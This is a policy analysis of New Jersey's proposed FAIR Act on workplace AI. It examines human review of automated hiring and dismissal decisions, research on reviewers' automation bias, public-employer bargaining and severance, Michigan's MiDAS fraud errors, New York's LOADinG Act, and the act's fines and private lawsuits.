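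Requiring a person to read every application would make the hiring rule very expensive for employers that receive many applications, and tired recruiters would skim. A sensible compromise would let a filter reject applicants without human review if they lack a legally required license. For rejections on less clear-cut grounds, people would need to check a sample regularly, and applicants would need a way to ask for a person to read their application. Section 8 may not give them one.

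### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European courts have already ruled on when a score counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

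"Solely" looks as easy to evade as "exclusively," and European regulators recognized this early. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Two Dutch rulings show how much depends on the evidence of that oversight. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and said a specialist team reviewed such cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic and ruled for the drivers.

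The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company produces and another uses. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that lenders make the decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't produced it. The German court that referred the case found that a low enough score almost always led to refusal. On December 7, 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the EU court reasoned, dividing the process between two companies would leave people without legal protection.

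The reasoning applies easily to hiring. If an employer interviews only applicants whom a vendor's model scores above 80, the score decides the outcome for everyone below 80, even if a recruiter formally closes each file. The ruling doesn't bind a New Jersey court, but the court would find "draws strongly" close to "determinatively," and the EU court's concern about evasion is the best argument for including "determinatively" in section 9. The ruling doesn't help with Ana and Ben, because the EU court never said how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it.

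In Europe, an employer that fits an exception may let software decide and offer human review afterward. Section 9 of the FAIR Act, as Gelman summarizes it, requires human review before the decision takes effect, and section 8 adds a right of appeal. The timing of the review matters a good deal to someone who lives from one paycheck to the next.

### A dismissed picker appeals

Suppose a warehouse dismisses pickers whose pace stays below 75 items an hour for two weeks. One picker picks 2,720 items in each 40-hour week, so the software calculates her pace as 68 items an hour and recommends dismissal. A supervisor on another shift sees two low scores, has no reason to doubt them, and approves the dismissal.

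The picker asks for her data under section 8. The scanner log shows long gaps on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, when she was training new staff instead of picking. The training took eight hours a week. Without those hours, she picked 2,720 items in 32 hours, or 85 an hour, well above the limit.

The score of 68 alone would not have helped her make this argument. The raw log would have helped somewhat, but she also needed the employer to tell her that the software divides by all paid hours, including hours spent on other work. A right to "see the data" should therefore include the rule that turns the data into a score. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data, that handing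 over a complex formula isn't enough, and that it may help to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

Giving a worker access to the data behind a decision is harder when the decision depends on a ranking. If the warehouse had dismissed its slowest ten pickers, she couldn't check her place without seeing the scores of the others, who have their own claim to privacy. A list of scores without names would usually be enough for her to check.

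The picker then appeals to a human reviewer. Gelman and Brodner mention the appeal but no deadlines for it. Under a similar California bill that failed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), a worker would have had 30 days to appeal, and the employer would have had 14 business days to answer and another 21 to correct any error. If everyone used all of the time allowed, the picker would wait about eleven weeks. At $20 an hour she would lose $8,800 in wages, so the appeal is worth little unless workers who win receive back pay. The time limit for appealing should also start when she receives the data, because otherwise an employer could shorten her time to appeal by sending it late.

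Who reviews the appeal matters as much as the timetable. If the supervisor who approved the dismissal also hears the appeal, it can succeed only if he finds that he made a mistake. Someone from another department would be a better choice, though still on the company's payroll. If that person has a chatbot draft the answer from the file, the picker may get a second automated decision instead of a human one. Section 9 arguably forbids the reviewer to rely on that draft, since refusing to reinstate her is also a decision about her job, but stating this in the bill would be safer.

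It is also uncertain what the reviewer has to decide. Most New Jersey employees without a union contract work "at will," so an employer may dismiss them for any lawful reason or for none. A reviewer could accept that the pace was 85 and still uphold the dismissal because the company had since decided to cut staff. Section 8 will protect workers better if a reviewer who finds a score was wrong must cancel any adverse action that depended on it. The employer could then start again on other grounds.

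The Center for Labor and a Just Economy, a research center at Harvard Law School, also recommends a right to appeal consequential automated decisions. Health insurance suggests how such a right works in practice. KFF (2025), a health policy organization, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of those they reconsidered. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 82%, but the 12% that were appealed are unlikely to include every mistake. Because few people appeal, appeals take employers little time. At a company that dismisses 300 people a year, a 12% rate would mean 36 appeals, which would take 144 hours at four hours each. But most people who could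 have won never appeal, so oversight before the decision matters more.

### Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Section 9 is based on the assumption that a person who sees a bad recommendation will often reject it. The best-known recent test of this in hiring is a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 528 people online. In each round, participants read a job description and chose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system, and the researchers controlled how biased these were.

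Participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about the same rate when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, and they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. In some conditions, the recommendations could still sway participants who rated them as poor or unimportant.

The study's design makes this result less surprising. Because the candidates were equally good, a participant lost nothing by following the recommendation and had no error to find in any single résumé. The bias existed only in the pattern across many choices. This is still a real limit on section 9, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can override a plainly wrong recommendation but can't see that the software has chosen white candidates in every close contest all month.

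The participants also weren't recruiters and had no stake in the outcome. Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025) addressed part of that objection in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research service. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had an effect. These results are a reason to fix the software before relying on a human reviewer.

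Better software can make human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 résumés each, with AI assistance of varying quality. Recruiters given a high-quality system put in less effort and judged candidates less accurately than those told to expect a poorer one. As hiring tools improve, they will make fewer errors, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

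Employers need reviewers who reject wrong recommendations and accept the rest, rather than reviewers who override more often as a matter of course. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work (*Discretion in Hiring*). Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who made more exceptions to its recommendations ended up with worse hires. Employers can fairly cite this against any rule that treats a high override rate as proof of good oversight.

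### What reviewers need

To oversee a system effectively, a reviewer needs information, time, authority and the willingness to disagree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) draws on philosophy and law to reach similar conditions. Section 9 requires trained people who can override the system, which covers authority and part of the information. It leaves time and willingness mostly to the employer.

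The most useful information for human reviewers is whatever the software doesn't have. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found evidence of this at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them of the fault. They had talked to the callers and could look up the families' records. The supervisor who dismissed the picker had only the score, and the training roster would have given him a similar way to check it.

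Explanations from the software are a weaker substitute. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found, in five experiments with 731 people, that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. This suggests that in a warehouse, "no scans from 8:00 to 12:00 on Tuesday" is a good explanation because a supervisor can check it against the roster, while "low engagement, 0.82 confidence" is a bad one.

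Time is the easiest of the four to measure, and an employer that allows 72 seconds to review a dismissal has chosen to allow too little. But more time doesn't guarantee more thought. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with the accuracy of people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the assistant did harm with or without time pressure. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

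People who are allowed to overrule software often don't do so. Polish job centers once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Counselors could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right in many of the other cases, but it is hard to believe that counselors really agreed with it 99% of the time about something as uncertain as a person's job prospects. Counselors with long queues had little to gain from changing a result, and they might have had to justify the change to a superior.

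Small burdens can also make reviewers more likely to accept an AI system's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people labeled images with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and some participants had to correct the errors they flagged. Those participants accepted more wrong suggestions, apparently because finding an error meant more work. Similarly, in many workplace systems, a manager can approve a dismissal with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it. Requiring a written reason for either decision would remove the imbalance. The experiment also found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, which employers might consider when choosing reviewers.

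The bill relies heavily on training, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half received correct diagnostic advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop, but it clearly didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. In the University of Washington study, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. Such a test is inexpensive and worth trying, though nobody knows whether it would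 keep working if recruiters took it repeatedly.

Changing the order of the steps looks more promising. Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong (*The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*). Wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before forming their own judgment than after. A supervisor could likewise read the picker's file and write down a provisional view before opening the software's recommendation. This takes longer, so it wouldn't suit a recruiter with 1,000 résumés. Dismissals are fewer and do more harm, so it seems reasonable for the law to require the extra half hour.

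### Green's criticism of oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules like section 9 can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government software. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, for reasons much like those in the experiments above, and that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool that the public would otherwise have rejected, because a human is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

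In the warehouse case, the criticism is that no one should dismiss people based on a pace score that ignores hours spent on training, and that adding a supervisor's signature lets the company keep doing so.

Supporters of the FAIR Act have a fairly good answer on blame, because the bill makes the employer and the vendor liable for violations, even if a supervisor was careless. They can also say that the bill has safeguards besides oversight. It bans unsafe quotas and the use of irrelevant traits, and it provides for an independent assessment that might have caught the faulty pace score before anyone used it. Green worries most about policies that rely on a human reviewer as the main justification for using a risky tool.

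Another reply is that the realistic alternative to an imperfect human check may be no check. Private employers don't need public approval to buy software, so removing section 9 wouldn't make them give up pace scores. This is true, but it answers only someone who would drop the oversight rule without replacing it. Green instead proposes shifting the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency went ahead.

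The FAIR Act could adopt the part about evidence without much redrafting, because section 3 already requires an assessment before deployment. The assessor could test the reviewers along with the software. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. An assessor might mix 20 wrong recommendations into 200 and have the managers who will do the reviews check them under their actual time limits. If they caught 16, the employer would have some reason to trust their reviews. If they caught four, the assessor should report that the company has no effective oversight of dismissals, whatever authority its managers have on paper.

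## Public employees and public benefits

Human oversight, which can protect workers from wrong judgments by software, does not help workers whose jobs the software has taken over. The FAIR Act mostly leaves private employers free to replace workers with software. Sections 11 to 13 would require public employers to bargain with their unions before doing so and to provide severance and health coverage to the employees they displace. The bill would also protect members of the public when agencies use software to decide who gets benefits.

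The legal reason for the different treatment is that federal labor law governs bargaining at most private companies but excludes state and local governments, so New Jersey can decide what its own agencies must negotiate. The economic reason is that customers may leave a company that automates its service badly, while someone claiming unemployment benefits can't go to a competing agency. But public employers answer to voters, and New Jersey's courts have long treated that as a reason to keep some decisions out of bargaining.

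### What public employers must negotiate now

The main test of whether a subject is negotiable comes from *Local 195*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1982. The state and several unions disagreed about whether contracts could cover subcontracting, the work week and transfers, according to *Scope of Negotiations in Public Employment*, a guide by the law firm Riker Danzig. As the court has since restated the test, a subject is negotiable only if it "intimately and directly" affects employees' work and welfare, no statute or regulation has already settled it, and an agreement would not significantly interfere with government policy. The Public Employment Relations Commission, a state agency, applies the test to individual disputes (New Jersey School Boards Association, 2016).

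Losing a job to a contractor affects an employee's welfare, but the New Jersey Supreme Court held that unions could not bargain over the decision to subcontract, because the choice between public employees and private firms is a matter of policy. It did accept a weaker clause in the existing contract, quoted by VanHofwegen in *Local 195, IFPTE v. State of New Jersey*, under which the state would meet the union "to discuss all incidences of contracting or subcontracting" that would lead to layoffs. A dissenting judge in the lower court would have made subcontracting negotiable and thought the other judges had ignored the employees' interests, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, *In Re IFPTE Local 195*.

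The New Jersey Supreme Court reached a similar result in a later case about layoffs in three municipalities. It reasoned that citizens hold the government accountable through politics, and that contract talks should not replace that process. It relied partly on the fact that towns were short of money after the financial crisis. In 2016 it ruled against a school board that had put teachers on unpaid furlough without negotiating, because pay and working hours are the clearest examples of negotiable subjects.

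### What the bill would change

Suppose a town has 20 clerks who process permits and wants software that would let it manage with 14. Today the town could probably decide to use the software without negotiating that decision, just as it could decide to hire a subcontractor, and the union could negotiate over matters such as notice and severance. Under the bill, the deployment itself would be a mandatory subject of bargaining, so the town would have to negotiate in good faith before going ahead. The union might propose retraining the six clerks or waiting until six people retire.

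The town would not have to agree. If talks fail, New Jersey law provides for a mediator and then a fact-finder, and most public employers can eventually impose their last offer. School boards can't, so a union of school employees might be able to block a deployment indefinitely. These employees already have unusual protection against outsourcing. A 2020 law bars school boards from subcontracting their work during a union contract, and requires boards to give notice and negotiate before subcontracting it after the contract expires.

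It is unclear how many jobs would have to be at risk before the duty applied. Gelman describes the Senate bill as covering deployments "likely to reduce employment," while Brodner says the Assembly bill concerns technology likely to cause "significant job losses." They may simply have paraphrased the bills differently, but the difference would matter for ordinary office software. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a free-market think tank's critique of New York's law, cites a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. In an office of 20 people who each work seven and a half hours a day, that equals slightly more than one full-time job. A town that planned to leave its next vacancy unfilled might have to bargain over a writing assistant under Gelman's wording but not under Brodner's.

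### A clerk with six years' service

Suppose the software displaces a permit clerk who earns $60,000 and has worked for the town for six years. Displaced employees with five or more years of service would get at least two years of severance and health coverage, and others would get at least one. Gelman does not define a year of severance, but if it means a year's full salary, the clerk would receive at least $120,000. If health coverage costs the town $15,000 a year, the total would be at least $150,000.

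A colleague on the same salary with four years and eleven months of service would cost the town half as much. That gives the town a reason to dismiss people just before their fifth anniversary. Payments that rose gradually with length of service would avoid the problem.

The town was already spending $75,000 a year on the clerk's salary and insurance, so for two years it would save nothing and would also have to pay for the software. If the clerk's share of the software costs $15,000 a year, the town would break even after two and a half years. It could avoid the severance by moving the clerk to another job, if the bill does not count a transferred employee as displaced. The campaign site, FAIR Act NJ, says workers would also be offered retraining, which would make such transfers easier.

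Private employees would get far less. New Jersey's law on mass layoffs gives them one week's pay for each year of service, according to Rutgers, or about $6,900 for someone with the clerk's salary and tenure. Zwicker's bill on job cuts linked to AI (S-4458) and its Assembly version, the New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026), would give displaced workers 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. At the state's usual rate of 60% of wages, the clerk would receive $18,000 over those weeks. Taxpayers without comparable protection may reasonably ask why they should fund $150,000 for a public employee.

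The Legislature does not appear to have published a fiscal estimate for the FAIR Act. Displacing 100 employees like this clerk would cost $15 million, but a government that cut the same 100 jobs as people retired would owe nothing. The total cost therefore depends mostly on whether public employers avoid layoffs because of the severance rule.

### The arguments over bargaining

Unions argue that automation can eliminate jobs too quickly for workers to prepare. Eric Richard, legislative director of the state AFL-CIO, told senators in June that electronic tolling had eliminated an 800-member union local within three weeks, according to the New Jersey Office of Legislative Services transcript. He said 600 members had lost their jobs "overnight" when utilities adopted electronic meter reading. His tolling account can't apply to all toll collectors, because the New Jersey Turnpike still employed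 them two decades after E-ZPass arrived. Even if the jobs disappeared more slowly than Richard remembers, workers with a few months' warning could have looked for other jobs or trained for them.

Bargaining can also improve the software. Permit clerks know which applications only look routine, while a vendor may not learn this until the software has approved, for example, a deck over a gas line. Managers could ask the clerks without a legal duty to bargain, but the clerks would have little reason to be candid if their answers made them easier to replace. A negotiated promise of retraining would give them more reason to share what they know.

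The Manhattan Institute argues against limits on public automation. It cites research in which AI raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14%, and an estimate that Britain's central government handles roughly 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year that software could largely automate. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work. The NJ AI Task Force likewise devoted part of its report to why the state should expand its use of generative AI. If negotiations delayed a system that halved the wait for disability payments, people who take no part in those negotiations would wait longer for their money. The institute adds that such limits benefit a well-organized group, while millions of residents each lose a little and have little reason to organize.

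These figures measure time saved, and an agency can use that time to clear a backlog without cutting any jobs, in which case the FAIR Act's bargaining duty would not apply. Delay is a more serious risk when an agency plans to cut jobs, because public contract talks in New Jersey can last more than a year. A limit of, say, 90 days on talks about a particular system would give the union time to propose alternatives without letting it delay the system indefinitely.

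### Automated decisions about benefits

The bill would protect benefit claimants much as it protects workers, so an agency would presumably have to tell claimants that it uses software, have a person review the decision, and let claimants challenge the decision.

Claimants can already appeal when the state denies them unemployment benefits. Richard complained that they may not know a computer made the decision, or that it relied on inaccurate data. He told the senators that AI is now deciding who is eligible. At the same hearing, the state's acting labor commissioner, Kevin Jarvis, described a more limited role for AI. He said the department uses it to translate documents, match job seekers with careers and help appeals examiners draft their decisions, and that it must never replace workers.

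The drafting tool is a borderline case. If an examiner hears the claimant, reaches a decision and then has the software write it up, a human has made the decision. That is less clear if the software proposes the outcome first, so examiners should record their own view before they open a draft, as managers should when reviewing dismissals.

Human review also takes time, and a late payment can leave someone unable to pay rent. An agency could limit the delay by letting software approve claims but not deny them. If it received 10,000 claims and the software approved 8,500, staff would review the other 1,500. At 20 minutes each, that would take 500 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for reviewing every claim. Some of the automatic approvals would be mistakes, but wrongly paying a claim usually does less harm than wrongly denying one from a person with no income.

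The same questions arise in many other programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes AI systems that affect food aid, Medicaid enrollment and disability payments for tens of millions of low-income Americans. It recommends that officials decide whether to use AI at all before they discuss how.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

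Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud, among other tasks, and reportedly cut about a third of its staff around the same time. For nearly two years, MiDAS could accuse people of fraud and impose penalties without human involvement. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated decisions and found that 20,965 (93%) were wrong.

One cause was that MiDAS sometimes took the quarterly pay an employer reported for a worker and spread it evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven. Dividing $7,800 by 13 would make it look as if the person had earned $600 every week, including the weeks on benefits. At Michigan's maximum benefit of $362 a week, the supposed overpayment would be $2,534. The penalty for fraud was four times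 that amount, so the state would demand a total of $12,670, before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and MiDAS treated a lack of response as evidence of fraud. The state eventually repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

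If the agency had mailed the worker in the example a notice with the weekly figures behind the accusation, the worker could have answered with a few pay stubs. Human review is a less certain remedy. The agency also examined 31,206 fraud decisions in which people had played some part, and 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but a reviewer who saw only the averaged wages, and not the original pay records, couldn't have spotted the mistake. The agency shouldn't collect money until the person has had a chance to respond.

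MiDAS applied fixed rules and would not count as AI under many definitions, but A-4981 also covers "other automated systems," according to Brodner.

### New York's changing law

In 2024, New York passed the LOADinG Act, which governs state agencies' use of automated decisions. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, barred agencies from using such systems without "continued and operational meaningful human review" for public assistance or for decisions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or welfare. Agencies also had to send impact assessments to the governor and legislature, according to the newsletter Byte Back, and the law protected state employees from displacement.

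The protections for the public never took effect. According to the Manhattan Institute, the legislature repealed the review and assessment rules in February 2025, restored versions of them in a law signed that December, and repealed them again in February 2026. NYSUT (2025), the state's teachers' union, attributes the human review rule to the February 2025 amendment. The rule is already in the 2024 text, so the union probably meant the original law.

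The employee protections survived each time and now cover nearly every public employer in New York. CSEA, a public employees' union, says in *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) that they prevent layoffs and cuts in hours or pay due to AI. The 2026 amendment, as the New York State Senate published it, also preserves school employees' union membership status. These rules expire in July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

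New York's job protections are stricter than New Jersey's would be. Public employers in New York may not transfer employees' existing duties to an AI system, even if nobody loses a job or pay. If the permit software counted as AI, a New York town couldn't give it the clerks' work even after six of them had retired, while a New Jersey town could do so after bargaining and would owe no severance. The FAIR Act therefore gives less cause for the Manhattan Institute's warning that such rules keep AI out of the work where it is most useful.

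New York's experience is more worrying for people who depend on public benefits. The reasons for the repeals are uncertain because the negotiations left little public record, but public employees had unions to defend their part of the law, and benefit claimants had no comparable lobby. The same could happen in New Jersey through a conditional veto.

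## Fines, lawsuits and vendor liability

Prosecutors, the state labor commissioner and workers could each enforce the FAIR Act. Other New Jersey bills on workplace AI mostly leave enforcement to the state. The NJ Employment Law Firm Blog describes two hiring bills that rely on civil fines of $500 to $1,500 and give applicants no right to sue. Senator Singleton's S-1840 would have the labor department or the attorney general pursue employers, according to BillTrack50.

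### Prosecutors and the labor commissioner

Section 18 makes a knowing and willful violation a disorderly persons offense, with a fine of $1,000 to $5,000 per affected employee for a first violation. Disorderly persons offenses, such as simple assault, are less serious than crimes under New Jersey law. Municipal courts usually hear these cases without a jury, but the prosecutor must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

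"Knowing and willful" means, roughly, that the employer knew what it was doing and did it on purpose. A manager's email telling a vendor to keep tracking workers during their breaks would be good evidence. A company that honestly misread the definition of a monitoring tool would have a defense. Prosecutors generally have only one year to bring a disorderly persons case, which is a short time to discover a violation hidden in software.

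The section also lets the labor commissioner impose administrative penalties, which are fines an agency sets itself, without a criminal trial. Employers can normally contest these fines at a hearing. The state would probably rely mainly on them, because agencies don't have to meet the criminal standard of proof.

Fines punish an employer without shutting off the software. A revised Connecticut bill would let that state's labor commissioner suspend the use of a decision system that violates its bias audit rules, according to a committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). If a scheduling program wrongly cuts some workers' hours every week, suspending it helps them more than fining their employer.

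### Workers' lawsuits

Section 19 creates a private right of action, so workers could sue without waiting for the state. A worker who won could get the job back (reinstatement) and recover lost wages (back pay). The court could add liquidated damages, set by a formula in the law, of up to 200% of what the worker lost. It could also make the employer pay the worker's attorney's fees. Few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth only a few thousand dollars.

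New Jersey's wage laws have allowed liquidated damages of up to 200% since 2019, and there is some evidence that damages on this scale deter violations. Galvin (2016), in *Deterring Wage Theft*, compared states before and after they toughened their wage laws. Employers violated minimum wage laws less often in states that adopted triple damages, which equal back pay plus 200%. But underpaid wages are easier to prove than a faulty algorithm, so the deterrent may be weaker for workplace AI.

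Punitive damages go beyond compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Under New Jersey's general rules, a worker seeking them must show by clear and convincing evidence that the employer acted with malice or with willful disregard for the harm it might cause. The same rules usually cap them at $350,000 or five times the compensation, whichever is more.

The civil fines are harder to interpret. Gelman describes them as "up to $10,000 per person for a first violation." If "person" means each worker, the maximum fine would grow with the size of the workforce. But statutes often use "person" for the company that breaks the law, in which case the maximum would be $10,000 in total. It is also unclear whether the workers or the state would receive the money.

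One worker could also bring a representative action, a suit on behalf of others in the same position. Without that option, a worker who never received a notice but lost no pay would have little reason to sue.

### A violation affecting 120 workers

Suppose a company with no previous violations starts scoring the pace of 120 packers without notifying them. It dismisses one for missing a quota it never disclosed, and he loses $20,000 in pay before finding another job. His lawyer works 300 hours at $500 an hour. The table assumes that "per person" means per worker and that the usual cap on punitive damages applies.

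| Remedy | Who seeks it | Amount | Does it depend on intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 fine | Prosecutor | $120,000 to $600,000 | Yes, knowing and willful |
| Back pay | Dismissed packer | $20,000 | Apparently not |
| Liquidated damages | Dismissed packer | Up to $40,000 | Unclear |
| Civil fines | Dismissed packer, for all 120 | Up to $1.2 million | Unclear |
| Punitive damages | Dismissed packer | Up to $350,000 | Yes, malice or willful disregard |
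| Attorney's fees | Dismissed packer | $150,000 | Apparently not |

If the company made an honest mistake and the judge awarded only back pay and fees, it would owe $170,000. If it broke the law deliberately and had to pay the maximum in every category, it would owe $2.36 million, plus any administrative penalties. Under the other reading of "person," the maximum would be $1.17 million.

A prosecution doesn't prevent a lawsuit, so the company could owe the section 18 fine in addition to everything the packer wins. He could recover the same $20,000 only once, even if the labor department also ordered the company to pay it. A court would probably reduce punitive damages of $350,000, because the US Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The judge might also decide that the liquidated damages had already punished the company enough.

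The civil fines make up about half of the maximum, and almost all of them would be for the 119 packers who lost no pay. Legislators therefore need to decide whether these fines require intent and who receives them. If the fines went to the state, the packer's lawyer would have less reason to pursue them.

### What workers could not sign away

Section 17 voids any waiver of the act's rights, such as a form in a new employee's paperwork that accepts tracking on weekends. Without section 17, employers could ask every new hire to sign such a form, and few people would refuse a job over it.

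Read literally, the ban could also cover agreements that help workers. The packer might want to accept $50,000 now and drop his lawsuit, but the company wouldn't pay if he could sue again the next day. Courts often distinguish between giving up a right in advance and settling a dispute that has already arisen, and section 17 should do so explicitly. New Jersey's law on mass layoffs offers a model, since it lets workers waive their guaranteed severance only with the approval of the labor commissioner or a court.

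Arbitration agreements are a bigger obstacle. Many employers require new hires to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually, which rules out representative actions. New Jersey's discrimination law already bans waivers, but in *Antonucci v. Curvature Newco* (2022) a state appeals court held that federal arbitration law overrides the ban. Federal law would probably override section 17 too for most private employees. *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* (Colvin, 2018) estimated that more than half of nonunion private-sector workers in the United States were bound by arbitration agreements. For them, section 19 would mostly provide a right to an individual hearing, and only the state could bring a case on behalf of a whole warehouse.

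### Would the state enforce the act without private suits?

The case for private suits is that agencies have too few staff. In 2024, the federal Wage and Hour Division had fewer than 800 investigators for about 165 million workers, or roughly one for every 200,000. New York City's weak enforcement of its AI hiring law suggests that agencies enforce AI rules no better. Private lawyers cost the state nothing, and they keep working when a new governor has other priorities.

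Lawsuits, like the complaints New York City relied on, can't uncover violations that workers don't know about. Private suits work best when the violation is visible, such as when a union knows that an employer introduced scanners without notice. Finding out that a program secretly predicts who will join a union requires an inspector who can demand documents.

Business groups object to the incentives that private suits create. Tomkowitz opposed such suits in two of the New York City bills, arguing that they "may encourage speculative litigation" and raise costs without necessarily making anyone safer. Tomkowitz also objected to combining them with civil and criminal penalties, as the FAIR Act does. In its warning about small and midsize firms in New York, SHRM cited legal exposure as well as audits.

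This objection deserves weight. Suppose the company in the packers' case had sent its notice 55 days in advance instead of 60, and nobody was disciplined. If its lawyers see a 10% chance of the full $1.2 million in civil fines, the expected loss is $120,000. Defending the case might cost another $150,000. The company would then expect to save money by settling for anything under $270,000, even though it has a 90% chance of avoiding the full fines and the five-day delay hurt nobody.

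Current discrimination law rarely produces this result. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) says that using an automated tool raises an issue under that law only when unlawful discrimination results. The FAIR Act would also penalize missing paperwork. Some of that paperwork matters a great deal, because workers can't challenge a quota they don't know about, but a short delay in providing it matters less.

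A New Jersey consumer law sets a penalty of at least $100 for each customer who receives a contract with illegal terms, and around 2016 lawyers used it to bring many class actions over the fine print on websites. In *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court limited the penalty to customers who had suffered some harm, though not necessarily a loss of money. Under the state's wage law, an employer can avoid liquidated damages for a first violation if it made an honest error, had reasonable grounds for its mistake, admits it and pays what it owes within 30 days. The FAIR Act could adopt a similar rule for late or incomplete notices.

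### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois has tested private suits on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Few did so for years. In 2019, in a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint at a Six Flags amusement park, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Lawyers have since filed well over a thousand suits, many of them about time clocks that read workers' fingerprints.

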